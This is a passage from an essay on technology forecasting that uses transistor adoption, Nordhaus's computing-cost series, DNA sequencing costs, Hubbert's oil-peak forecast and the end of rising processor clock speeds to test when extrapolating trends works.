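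The table compares this forecast with actual sales. The transistor figures for 1957 to 1962 come from Langlois and Steinmueller, and the tube figures up to 1962 from The Radio Annual. Both figures for 1966 come from the Tariff Commission.

| Year | Transistors forecast (millions) | Transistors sold (millions) | Tubes sold (millions) | Transistors per 100 tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | – | 13 | 464 | 3 |
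| 1957 | 26 | 29 | 456 | 6 |
| 1958 | 59 | 47 | 397 | 12 |
| 1959 | 125 | 82 | 433 | 19 |
| 1960 | – | 128 | 393 | 33 |
| 1961 | – | 191 | 375 | 51 |
| 1962 | – | 240 | 361 | 67 |
| 1966 | – | 706 | 361 | 195 |

Transistor sales were 300 million in 1963, 407 million in 1964 and 608 million in 1965. Tube sales were 361 million in both 1962 and 1966, and if they stayed near that level in between, transistors overtook them around the beginning of 1964. This almost certainly happened by 1965, when transistor sales exceeded tube sales in their best year. The forecast derived from Gernsback's figures was therefore about three years too early.

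The crossing came late because transistor sales grew more slowly than the industry had forecast. They reached 82 million in 1959, a third below the forecast, and passed 125 million one year later than expected. A recession in 1957 and 1958 may account for some of the shortfall. The forecast also assumed constant tube sales, but tube sales fell, which should have brought the crossing forward.

The ratio also didn't follow a straight line. It more than doubled in 1957 but rose by only about 30% in 1962. A forecaster using actual sales through 1959 would have predicted a crossing in early 1962, still about two years too early.

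One likely reason for the slowdown is that the two devices were not yet competing for the same customers. Fisher and Pry's model assumes a single market in which each new unit displaces an old one. In 1963 the armed forces and the space program bought 47% of American transistors by value, and industry, including computer makers, bought another 37%. Television sets accounted for $0.3 million of a total of about $252 million. Most tubes went into televisions and household radios, so transistors could outsell tubes while replacing few of them in their main market.

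Owners of tube sets also had to keep buying tubes. Replacements made up 18% of tube sales in 1950 and 40% in 1957, while the number of televisions in American homes rose from 11 million to 47 million. Total tube sales thus reflected decisions made years earlier. The number of tubes sold for new sets was a better guide to what designers were choosing, and it fell 34% between 1955 and 1962.

Extending the transistor's own sales trend would have given a less accurate date than the substitution model. Radio & Television News' *Transistor Industry* (1956) reported sales of more than one million in 1954 and more than three million in 1955. Sales then rose roughly fourfold to 13 million in 1956. Another three years at that pace would have meant more than 800 million transistors in 1959, ten times the actual number. Transistors would have overtaken tubes in 1958 or 1959, about five years too early.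 Even so, that forecast would have been right about which device would win, unlike Gernsback's.

Lachenbruch's 1968 column has the same mismatch between numbers and conclusion. His marketing expert expected the share of color sets using only or mainly tubes to fall from 83% in 1968 to 48% in 1970. The number of hybrid or all-transistor sets made for every 100 of these would therefore rise from 20 to 108. If the ratio kept growing at that rate, mainly-tube sets would make up about 15% of production by 1972. Hybrids still contained some tubes, but on this trend tubes would lose their dominance in their largest remaining market within four years.

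### Which uses changed first

Transistors generally replaced tubes sooner in products where the tube's heater was a bigger burden. Hearing aids and portable radios ran on batteries, so a heater that wasted over half a watt per tube was a serious problem. According to TWICE's *CTA Centennial Part 3*, the first transistor radio, the Regency, appeared in 1954. In Japan, transistor radios used about two-thirds of all the transistors made in 1957 and 1958. Radios that plugged into the wall still used tubes in 1963.

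Military buyers cared more about performance than price, and between 1955 and 1959 they paid about four times as much per transistor as civilian buyers did. The US government bought 36% to 39% of the semiconductor industry's output from 1955 to 1958, and 48% in 1960. Langlois and Steinmueller argue that this income let American companies learn how to make transistors, especially silicon ones, well before ordinary customers would have paid for them. The 1957 price was therefore a poor basis for predicting whether the transistor would spread, because some buyers were willing to pay it and their orders helped bring it down.

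Computers came next, as de Forest had expected. Time reported that semiconductors were 99.9% reliable, against 80% to 95% for comparable tubes. With thousands of tubes in one machine, even a low failure rate meant constant repairs. By 1963 computer makers were buying $41.6 million worth of transistors a year, slightly more than the makers of all consumer products combined. Computing power per dollar kept rising as transistors replaced tubes.

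Television was the last large market to switch to transistors. A television ran on mains power, contained far fewer tubes than a computer and needed high voltages, which suited tubes. The average color set imported into the United States contained 20 tubes in 1968, 16 in 1970 and 9 in 1972, according to the 1974 Tariff Commission study. In black-and-white sets, the number fell only from 12 to 10. American factories still shipped 160 million tubes in 1972, 17 years after the peak. By then, tubes were used mostly in high-voltage and high-current circuits and as spare parts for old equipment.

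Some tubes survived much longer. The picture tube, itself a vacuum tube, lasted until flat screens replaced it. Engineers still use microwave tubes where they need high power at high frequency. Some guitarists and listeners prefer the sound of tube amplifiers, and lcamtuf's measurements show one technical reason, which is that a tube responds to small signals more evenly than most transistors do. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cool Sound of Tubes* describes how prices for vintage equipment soared while small manufacturers made new models. Gernsback's claim that tubes were "here to stay" was therefore literally true, but it was no help to a company deciding whether to build another tube factory.

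### What happened to the tube makers

The companies with the most to lose recognized the transistor's value early. AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented it, licensed the patents widely and invited other companies to learn how to make it. One of its vice presidents later recalled that if the transistor was as big as they thought, "we couldn't keep it to ourselves". RCA, Sylvania and Westinghouse were all working on transistors by 1952. In 1959 AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight established tube companies did half of the industry's privately funded semiconductor research and received 78% of the government's research money, but they made only 37% of semiconductor sales.

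In 1955 five of the ten leading American sellers of transistors were established tube companies: Philco, Sylvania, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse. By 1965 Texas Instruments, Motorola and Fairchild were the top three semiconductor makers. By 1975 RCA was the only one of the five tube companies among the ten leading makers of integrated circuits, the chips that combine many transistors, and it ranked eighth. O'Reilly's *Ambidextrous Organizations* calls the change between 1955 and 1982 an almost complete turnover in leadership, in an industry whose tube business had been worth about $700 million a year.

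Langlois and Steinmueller describe the transistor as a "competence-destroying" innovation for tube factories, meaning that it made their existing skills obsolete. But the same companies also made radios, televisions and military equipment, which transistors could improve, so they had good reason to adopt it. Part of the problem was how they were organized. The semiconductor business was a small part of a company like General Electric, so it got less attention from top managers and less freedom to act than at Texas Instruments and Fairchild, where semiconductors dominated the company's strategy.

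Small companies could also focus on a single growing use. General Transistor started in 1954 with $105,000 and specialized in transistors for computers, despite advice that only giant firms could hold a market. Time reported that it sold $1.1 million worth in 1956 and expected to sell $5.5 million worth in 1958. Fairchild's planar process, a way of making many transistors at once on a slice of silicon, soon made obsolete most of the production lines that the military had helped pay for, so investing early in transistor production gave companies little protection.

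The older companies also assigned engineers to unsuccessful research. Westinghouse put about 50 professionals on molecular electronics, an Air Force project that was one of several failed military miniaturization programs. Texas Instruments and Fairchild instead developed the integrated circuit through private work. Langlois and Steinmueller suggest that RCA and Westinghouse may have fallen behind partly because they were so heavily involved in the military programs.

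Japanese tube makers did much better with transistors than their American rivals. They were smaller, so they had less to lose by abandoning tubes. Their market was also growing so fast that a company that failed to keep up would quickly lose its share. They put transistors into cheap radios for export, and from 1956 to 1968 Japan sold more semiconductors abroad than it bought.

Most of the American companies left the tube business as it shrank. RCA closed its tube plant in Cincinnati, and by January 1974 RCA, General Electric and GTE Sylvania made nearly all the receiving tubes still produced in the United States.

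## Computing power across successive technologies

Most tube makers lost their lead when transistors replaced tubes, but computing power kept growing. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) compared the cost of calculation on each kind of machine and found that progress after about 1940 was "virtually unbroken" from one technology to the next. Someone forecasting calculations per dollar did not need to know whether the transistor would replace the tube. This is the best evidence that a trend can continue after its original device is replaced, and some AI forecasters now rely on the same reasoning.

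### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the argument famous with his chart of calculations per second per $1,000. The chart covers five paradigms, and he gives examples of them in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). The first was electromechanical machines, which counted the 1890 US census. Next came the relay machines of the wartime code-breakers, and then vacuum-tube computers, one of which CBS used in 1952 to predict Eisenhower's election. Transistors and integrated circuits followed.

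In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as the old one levels off. The combined record curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time had shrunk from three years to one by the end of the century. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Five past successions do not guarantee a sixth, so the argument also needs a reason to expect more successors. One reason is that demand for calculation outlasts any one device. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine could add a column of figures in a sixth of the time it took by hand. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The buyers wanted sums, and they would have bought any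 machine that produced them more cheaply.

A large market also attracts several lines of research at once. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that at least twenty paradigms were candidates to replace the integrated circuit, and that nobody could necessarily tell which would prevail. The forecaster needs only one of them to work. If five candidates each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. In practice, candidates often share an obstacle, which lowers that figure.

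Money then moves to whichever candidate works. In a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil argued that research on a successor speeds up once people can see the end of the current paradigm. He also pointed out that the transistor already had a market in radios and other small uses when the computer industry needed it. Nordhaus's dates fit this account, since each new technology overlaps with the one it replaced. His transistor computers begin in 1956 and his tube computers end in 1961, while microprocessors begin in 1971 and the earlier transistor machines end in 1979.

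Transistors began replacing vacuum tubes before improvement in tubes had levelled off. RCA was still shrinking tubes in 1959, when transistor computers were already on sale. Kurzweil simplifies this history when he says that engineers shrank the tube until they could no longer keep the vacuum, and that the transistor then took over.

Kurzweil's forecast of the next paradigm has also done poorly. In 2002 he expected the parts of a transistor to be a few atoms wide within about twelve years, and he favored three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, as the successor. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but the leading processors of 2026 still use silicon transistors. He had said the successor would be hard to pick, so the failure counts against his specific choice more than against his general argument.

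### Nordhaus's cost series

Nordhaus's 2007 study covers 253 devices and measures their speed relative to hand calculation. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Nordhaus timed additions for early machines and used standard tests on tasks such as compressing files and playing chess for later ones, then linked the results into one index. He divided the cost of owning and running each machine by its speed. After adjusting for inflation, computing in 2006 was about seven trillion times cheaper than calculation by hand.

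An index that links results from different tests can drift. In a check for drift, a Dell personal computer did 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions 470 billion times as fast as a person would, compared with the index's estimate of 410 billion.

Nordhaus also estimated how fast the cost fell in each decade, which allows a simple test of the function-level forecast. In the table, a hypothetical forecaster at the start of each decade extends the rate of the previous period. The rates come from a curve fitted to the whole record, so a real forecaster would have had slightly different numbers.

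| Period | Machines in Nordhaus's data | Time for cost to halve | Forecast fall in cost | Actual fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | mostly tubes | 1.5 years | 1.06-fold | 91-fold |
| 1955–65 | tubes, then transistors | 1.6 years | 91-fold | 70-fold |
| 1965–75 | transistors, first microprocessors | 1.9 years | 70-fold | 38-fold |
| 1975–85 | mostly microprocessors | 3.2 years | 38-fold | 9-fold |
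| 1985–95 | microprocessors | 0.9 years | 9-fold | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2005 | microprocessors | 1.1 years | 1,700-fold | 440-fold |

The 1955 forecast spanned the replacement of the vacuum tube and was off by a factor of only 1.3. The 1965 forecast, which covered the arrival of the first microprocessors, was off by less than a factor of two. These two forecasts are the strongest evidence for forecasting a function, such as computing power, rather than a particular technology.

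The 1945 forecast failed. For decades, the cost of computing had fallen by only 0.6% a year, a rate Nordhaus could not distinguish from zero. Electronic machines then made computing 91 times cheaper in ten years. He puts the break in the trend at about 1944. Here the new technology did not continue the earlier trend in the cost of computing, which had been almost flat.

The other large miss, in 1985, happened without a change of device. Microprocessors were in use before and after, yet the forecast was too low by a factor of nearly 200. Nordhaus also could not explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s. Tracking the function protects a forecaster against a change of device, but the rate of progress can still change for other reasons.

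### How much depends on the measure

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree about how quickly computing became cheaper in the first half of the twentieth century. Kurzweil's rate, a doubling of computing power per dollar every three years, implies that computing became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1910 and 1950. Nordhaus's fitted rates imply that it became about 12 times cheaper over the same period.

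Data on the computing power of machines built before 1945 are poor. Nordhaus based much of his 2001 draft on figures from Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and he got no useful answer when he asked how they had rated these early machines. Kurzweil's list of sources, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, also includes Moravec's data, along with magazine articles and websites on computer history. Because Kurzweil's chart and Nordhaus's first series share sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nordhaus's 2007 series has a better basis, since its figures for 1945 to 1961 come mostly from US Army surveys of the machines themselves. For the years before 1940, he had found some data on 32 technologies but considered only 12 reasonably reliable.

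Even with perfect records, the earliest machines would be hard to rate. The tabulator of the 1890 census could count people in categories very quickly, but it couldn't subtract, multiply or divide. Speed also depended on the operator. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best calculator operator in four events out of five. A newly licensed abacus user, however, was only about 10% faster than someone with pencil and paper.

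Kurzweil also chose his machines in hindsight. He described them as famous computers, and a machine often becomes famous because it was unusually fast or cheap for its time. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who extended the chart to 2016 in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), describes each point as the best price-performance of its day, so the chart leaves out the many machines that did not advance the record.

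The best-known criticism of this kind of evidence is Ilkka Tuomi's 2002 paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, which says that Moore's law "never was valid." Tuomi's main complaint was that the law's meaning kept changing. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and said the number doubled every year. In 1975 he counted the components on the most complex chips and expected a doubling every two years. In the 1980s people began to speak of transistors doubling every 18 months. In the 1990s they applied the law to processor power, and then to computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi argued that this let people choose whichever data agreed with the law.

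He found an example in Moore's 1975 talk. Moore's earlier forecast implied about 65,000 components on a chip by that year. Moore calculated that chips had become about 20 times larger and their parts 32 times denser since 1959, which explained a 640-fold increase in components. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness." But his example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components and treated it in the calculation as if it had 64,000.

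Kurzweil replied in 2003 that a steady doubling is still exponential growth even if it takes longer than 18 months. That is true, but it doesn't settle how long the doubling takes, and small differences in the rate compound. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by roughly 20% a year relative to other prices, which implies that computers became about a thousand times cheaper. Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computing power fell by about 51% a year over the same period, which implies a drop of about 50 million times. Both annual rates are logarithmic.

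Nordhaus's explanation is that the two series measure different things. The government estimates what a computer is worth from its components and features, while he measures how fast it calculates. Computers had also come to do more than calculate. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The rest paid for disks, ports, software and assembly, which did not get cheaper nearly as fast. So Tuomi and Kurzweil both had real data to support them, and a forecaster has to decide before looking at the results whether "computing" means the whole computer or only its calculations.

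### Computing since 2005

Chip makers stopped raising clock speed in the mid-2000s, which provided a more recent test of the argument. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using test scores and launch prices for ordinary processors. It averaged four versions of the scores. The cost of computing halved about every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005 and about every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015. After 2015 it barely fell, although that average includes one test on which the cost rose.

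The successor was a chip from outside the mainstream, the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once. Companies designed GPUs for video games, and from about 2010 researchers increasingly used them for machine learning. The cost per calculation on GPUs halved about every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and about every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. This fits Kurzweil's argument, since a device with its own small market took over when progress in the main one slowed.

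But the cost of computing fell more slowly after 2005. A forecaster in 2005 who extended the rate of the previous five years would have expected computing to become about 2,000 times cheaper by 2022. On ordinary processors it became about ten times cheaper. Computing on GPUs became about 70 times cheaper between 2006 and 2022, but only for work that can be split into many parallel parts. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline continued and slowed only from the mid-2010s, but in their own figures the rate fell by about half after 2005, even in the series that combine both kinds of chip.

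Jurvetson's updated chart shows a much faster rate, a doubling every year over its latest thirty years. At that rate, the gain between 2006 and 2015 would be 500-fold, while Coyle and Hampton's GPU data show a gain of about 19-fold. Jurvetson plotted the best machines, whereas Coyle and Hampton fitted a line through 470 observations of GPUs, good and bad.

### Curves that run to infinity

Some forecasters have extended accelerating trends much too far, and the mathematics makes this easy to do. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reexamined six of the function-level records that Koh and Magee had assembled, covering the storage, transmission and processing of information. They kept only the points that set a new record, and fitted a curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

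*y* = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

Here *y* is performance and *t* is time, while *α* and *β* set the starting level and the speed. When *λ* is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential. When *λ* is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, and performance becomes infinite when the doubling time reaches zero. Nagy and colleagues found a negative *λ* in all six records and rejected the constant exponential for each.

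They did not believe that performance would become infinite. They also tried a double exponential and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, which matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. They located the break statistically rather than choosing it themselves, citing Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments." Koh and Magee had published the data in 2006, so the records stop at about the time the cost of computing began to fall more slowly.

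The American historian Henry Adams made a forecast of this kind a century earlier. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how he started from the growth of coal extraction, proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 and later applied it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Adams got his dates by dividing history into phases and assuming that each lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. The dates depended on the length of the mechanical phase, which was uncertain. If that phase began in 1600 and lasted 300 years, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If it lasted 400 years, the limit would come in about 2025.

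Adams had estimated that world coal output doubled every ten years or so. At that rate, output today would be about 5,000 times its 1900 level, but it is actually about ten times that level. The forecast would also have failed if it had covered energy from all sources instead of coal alone, because the world's total energy use has grown only about fifteenfold.

The speed of vehicles is a more instructive failure, because new technologies did keep replacing old ones for a long time. In the 1960s, forecasters including Robert Ayres drew envelope curves, which are smooth lines over the tops of the S-curves of successive technologies. For speed, the line ran from horses through trains, cars and aircraft to rockets. Kurzweil used the same method, and the historical record must have looked just as convincing in the 1960s. An experimental electric railcar reached 210 kilometers per hour in Germany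 in 1903, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 40,000 in 1969, so the top speed doubled about every nine years. Extending that trend to 2025 gives more than three million kilometers per hour.

No crew has gone much faster than Apollo 10. Passenger jets fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003. Doubling a vehicle's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and, in air, greatly increases drag. Each gain in speed therefore takes more energy than the last, and few travelers would pay for it.

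### DNA sequencing

The cost of DNA sequencing, the reading of the order of chemical letters in a genome, fell much faster after a new method arrived. Before then, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome at the centers it funds fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007. That is a halving roughly every 20 months.

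After the centers replaced the Sanger method in 2008, the cost fell to about $7,700 by October 2011. Extrapolating the old trend would have given about $1.3 million, roughly 170 times the actual cost.

Forecasters who extrapolated the new trend would also have done badly. The cost had fallen more than 900-fold in four years, and another four years at that pace would have brought it to about $8 in 2015. The actual cost was about $1,200 in 2015 and about $500 in 2022.

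The new machines also read much shorter fragments than the Sanger method does. Short fragments are easier to match against a genome that scientists have already assembled than to piece together from nothing. The institute assumes 30 readings of each letter for the short-fragment machines and six for the Sanger method, and its figures adjust for this difference. They leave out much of the later analysis, which did not get cheaper as quickly, so the total cost of learning something from a genome fell by less than the cost of producing the data.

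### When a function-level trend has held

In the cases where progress continued, the successor already had paying customers when the old device slowed down. Transistors were in hearing aids and portable radios, GPUs were in game machines, and the new DNA sequencers had been on sale for two or three years before the large centers switched. A successor already on sale is much better evidence that progress will continue than a list of candidates in laboratories, such as Kurzweil's twenty. The chemical rocket had no such successor, since the United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s and then canceled the program.

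The successful functions were also far from their physical limits. A machine can store a bit or read a letter of DNA with very little material and energy, so engineers could keep reducing both for decades, whereas a vehicle has to carry its passengers. Buyers also found new uses for computing and sequencing each time the price fell, and their spending funded the next round of research. Few airline passengers wanted to pay the price of flying faster.

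Where these conditions held, forecasters could reasonably expect the function to keep improving, but they could not predict how quickly. Nordhaus's rates for the decades after 1945 range from 22% to 74% a year, so even a forecaster certain that computing would keep getting cheaper would have had to allow for a gain of between 9-fold and 1,700-fold over ten years.

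## Forecasts from a limit: oil production and processor speed

Some forecasters estimate the most that a resource or technique can deliver, then work out when growth must slow to stay under that limit. In principle, this predicts stalls that an extended trend line misses. The most famous example is a 1956 forecast that American oil production would soon peak. It looked right for almost forty years, then went badly wrong when drillers found another way to get oil out. Processor clock speed hit a limit in the mid-2000s that has largely held.

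### Hubbert's method

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an oil industry meeting in San Antonio that US output would probably start to fall within about fifteen years. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) showed that American crude oil production had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Producers pumped 100 million barrels in 1903, and ten doublings from there would mean 100 billion barrels a year, about 40 times the output of 1955. No finite resource could support that for long, and growth had slowed since about 1930.

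To estimate when growth would stop, he used two facts about any resource of fixed size. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. And if *P* is production per year, adding up *P* over all years gives the total that anyone will ever produce:

*Q*(total) = ∫ *P* d*t*

On a graph of yearly production, this total is the area under the curve, so a forecaster who knows the total can draw only curves that enclose that area. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) points out that Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and adopted the logistic formula only later. In the logistic version, cumulative production follows an S-curve, and yearly production, which is the slope of that curve, is bell-shaped.

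The method therefore depends on the estimated total. Hubbert started with an estimate of 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States, by L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil. He raised it to 130 billion because recent production suggested it was too low, then added 20 billion for offshore fields, for a total of 150 billion. Each rectangle on his graph paper stood for 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles, and Americans had already used up slightly more than two. He could hardly draw such a curve without a peak at about 1965. When he redrew it with 200 billion barrels, adding the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields, the peak moved only to about 1970.

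A rough calculation shows why the date of the peak was much less sensitive to errors in the estimated total than one might expect. A symmetrical production curve peaks when half the oil is gone. By the end of 1955 producers had taken 52.5 billion barrels, so with a total of 150 billion they were 22.5 billion short of halfway, or about nine years at the 1955 rate. With a total of 200 billion, halfway comes 25 billion barrels later. But by then producers would be pumping around 3 billion a year, so a third more oil delays the peak by about eight years. Hubbert's hand-drawn curves gave a delay of five years.

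### The peak and the decline

American oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.64 million barrels a day, according to government figures reproduced in Petroleum Insights' *United States Crude Oil Production, 1970-2010* (2011). That was the later of Hubbert's two dates. He expected a peak of around 3 billion barrels a year, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, but the country produced 3.5 billion.

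The decline was less smooth than a bell curve. In 1985 the country still produced 8.97 million barrels a day, only 7% below the peak. Output then fell almost every year, to 4.95 million barrels a day in 2008, about half the 1970 level. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* compares actual output up to 2000 with the 200-billion-barrel curve and finds that output was slightly above the curve from 1985, largely because of the far offshore Gulf of Mexico and Alaska, which Hubbert's estimate had left out.

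Hubbert's reputation grew with the decline, and the forecasts became more ambitious. In 1956 he had used the same method to predict that world production would peak in about 2000, based on an estimated total of 1,250 billion barrels. In 1977 President Carter told Americans that world production could probably keep rising for another six or eight years. Deming reports that world output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018.

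### The reversal

American output began to rise again in 2009. The new oil came mainly from shale and other "tight" rocks, whose pores connect so poorly that little oil flows into an ordinary vertical well. Drillers now use horizontal drilling, turning the well sideways to run along the oil-bearing layer. They then use hydraulic fracturing, pumping in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and prop the cracks open.

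US crude oil production rose for seven years in a row, reaching 9.42 million barrels a day in 2015, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *U.S. crude oil production in 2015 was the highest since 1972* (2016). It dipped in 2016, then passed 10 million in November 2017, a monthly record that EIA's *U.S. production of crude oil grew 5% in 2017* (2018) attributes mostly to tight rock. The yearly total passed the 1970 peak in 2018. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, 42% above 1970, and forecasts 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027.

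Alaska and the deep Gulf pushed output above Hubbert's curve in the 1980s, but they cannot explain the new record. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) puts output from the Lower 48 states, excluding the Gulf, at 11.3 million barrels a day, more than the whole country produced in 1970. Deming calculates that output in 2019 was more than 13 times the figure on Hubbert's main curve and more than six times the figure on the higher curve.

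### The input that failed

Hubbert's geometry was sound, since nobody can pump more oil than the ground holds, but his estimate of the US total was too low. By the end of 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than his upper estimate, and output was still close to its record.

That total depended on 1956 drilling methods as much as on geology, because he had defined it as oil "producible by methods now in use". He wrote that those methods recovered only about a third of the oil underground, so 150 billion recoverable barrels implied about 450 billion in the ground, not counting the oil in tight rock.

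Hubbert considered better extraction methods but judged that they would spread too slowly to change the date of the peak within the next 10 or 15 years. He expected them mainly to soften the decline afterwards. He was right about the date of the peak, for which he needed to look only 15 years ahead. But his curve extended for another century, and he had no comparable argument that extraction methods would stay much the same for that long.

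Hubbert's own paper described a case in which new technology led to a second peak in oil production. Production in Illinois had peaked and then declined for about 25 years, because glacial deposits covered most of the state and geologists could find oil only where rock was exposed at the surface. In 1937 companies began exploring with seismographs, which map buried rock from the echoes of shock waves. Production reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first. Hubbert explained this correctly and even expected a third cycle in Illinois, yet he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

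Deming goes too far in concluding from this that a single curve had "little to no predictive validity", since the curve predicted the peak to within its stated range and described the next few decades reasonably well. Deming's stronger objection is that a bell-shaped production record does not show that a resource is running out, because falling demand produces the same shape. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, followed a neat Hubbert curve while plenty of coal remained in the ground.

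Hubbert's critics had the better estimate of the total. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez predicted that improved techniques and new discoveries would prove an estimate of 150 to 200 billion barrels too low, and he cited a government figure of 300 billion. In 1959 Vincent McKelvey, later the director of the US Geological Survey, argued that ingenuity could enlarge resources "to an unpredictable extent". But McKelvey's argument gave planners no figure to use. For the fifty years after 1957, Hubbert's curve would have been a far better guide for planning American oil imports than Gonzalez's optimism.

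The total also depends on price. Oil executives surveyed in March 2026 said that new wells in the two largest basins of the Permian, the main shale region, needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). At $40 a barrel, much of that oil would in practice not be recoverable.

### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

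A processor's clock sets the pace at which its transistors switch, and for decades engineers raised that pace by making the transistors smaller. The rule that made this possible is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

power = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension, and the voltage, to 0.7 of its old size. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49 of what it was. Its area is also 0.49 of what it was. The chip therefore runs 40% faster with twice as many transistors in the same space, and each square millimeter gives off no more heat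 than before.

If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per square millimeter doubles with each generation.

Two kinds of leakage stopped engineers from continuing. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But electrons have thermal energy, so a few get across even when the transistor is off. At room temperature, this leakage rises by at least about tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change that. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate. In its November announcement of a new transistor design, Intel (2001) reported that this layer was down to 0.8 nanometers, about three atoms thick, and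 that the current passing through it was becoming one of the largest uses of power on a chip.

Engineers fixed the gate leak by changing the materials in the gate and its insulator (Intel, 2007), and transistors kept shrinking. Current still leaked across transistors that were switched off. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes how hard it was to get voltage below 1 volt and dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007. The speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips had already stopped rising in late 2004, at 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion cycles a second).

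### The forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 gigahertz

The industry had good reason to make bold forecasts of clock speed, because an earlier forecast had been too low. In 1989 Intel extended twenty years of data to predict a processor running at more than 250 MHz in 2000. In February 2000, Intel (2000) demonstrated systems that ran at 1 GHz, four times as fast, and were about to go on sale.

In December 2000, Intel expected 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (Bekker, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, 2000). The following June, it predicted speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007 (Intel, 2001). In August, it launched a 2 GHz Pentium 4 and a day later showed a 3.5 GHz prototype (CIOL, *Intel displays 3.5 GHz Pentium 4*). In December, a week after Intel's warning about leakage and heat, *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (Route Fifty, 2001) still reported a projection of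 20 GHz or more in six years.

At an engineering conference in February 2001, Pat Gelsinger, then in charge of processor architecture at Intel, showed that chips would soon need impossible amounts of power if existing trends continued (*Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, 2001). According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), he warned that their heat would match a nuclear reactor's by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later. Yet his paper predicted that the processor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz, with a billion transistors and a trillion operations a second. Intel's six-core desktop chip of 2010 did have over a billion transistors, and graphics chips had passed a trillion operations a second by then, but the clock speed forecast was far too high.

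The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), which describes itself as a worldwide consensus reaching 15 years ahead, gave more cautious figures. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces its tables, including the supply voltage assumed for each year, which makes it possible to check which input failed. The fourth column below shows the forecast recalculated assuming that voltage stuck at 1 volt and that the chip could use no more power than planned, so clock speed falls with the square of the voltage ratio. The last column gives approximate top speeds for Intel's desktop chips, including short bursts.

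| Year | Roadmap clock speed (GHz) | Assumed supply voltage | Roadmap speed recalculated at 1 volt (GHz) | Fastest Intel desktop chips (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.0–3.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
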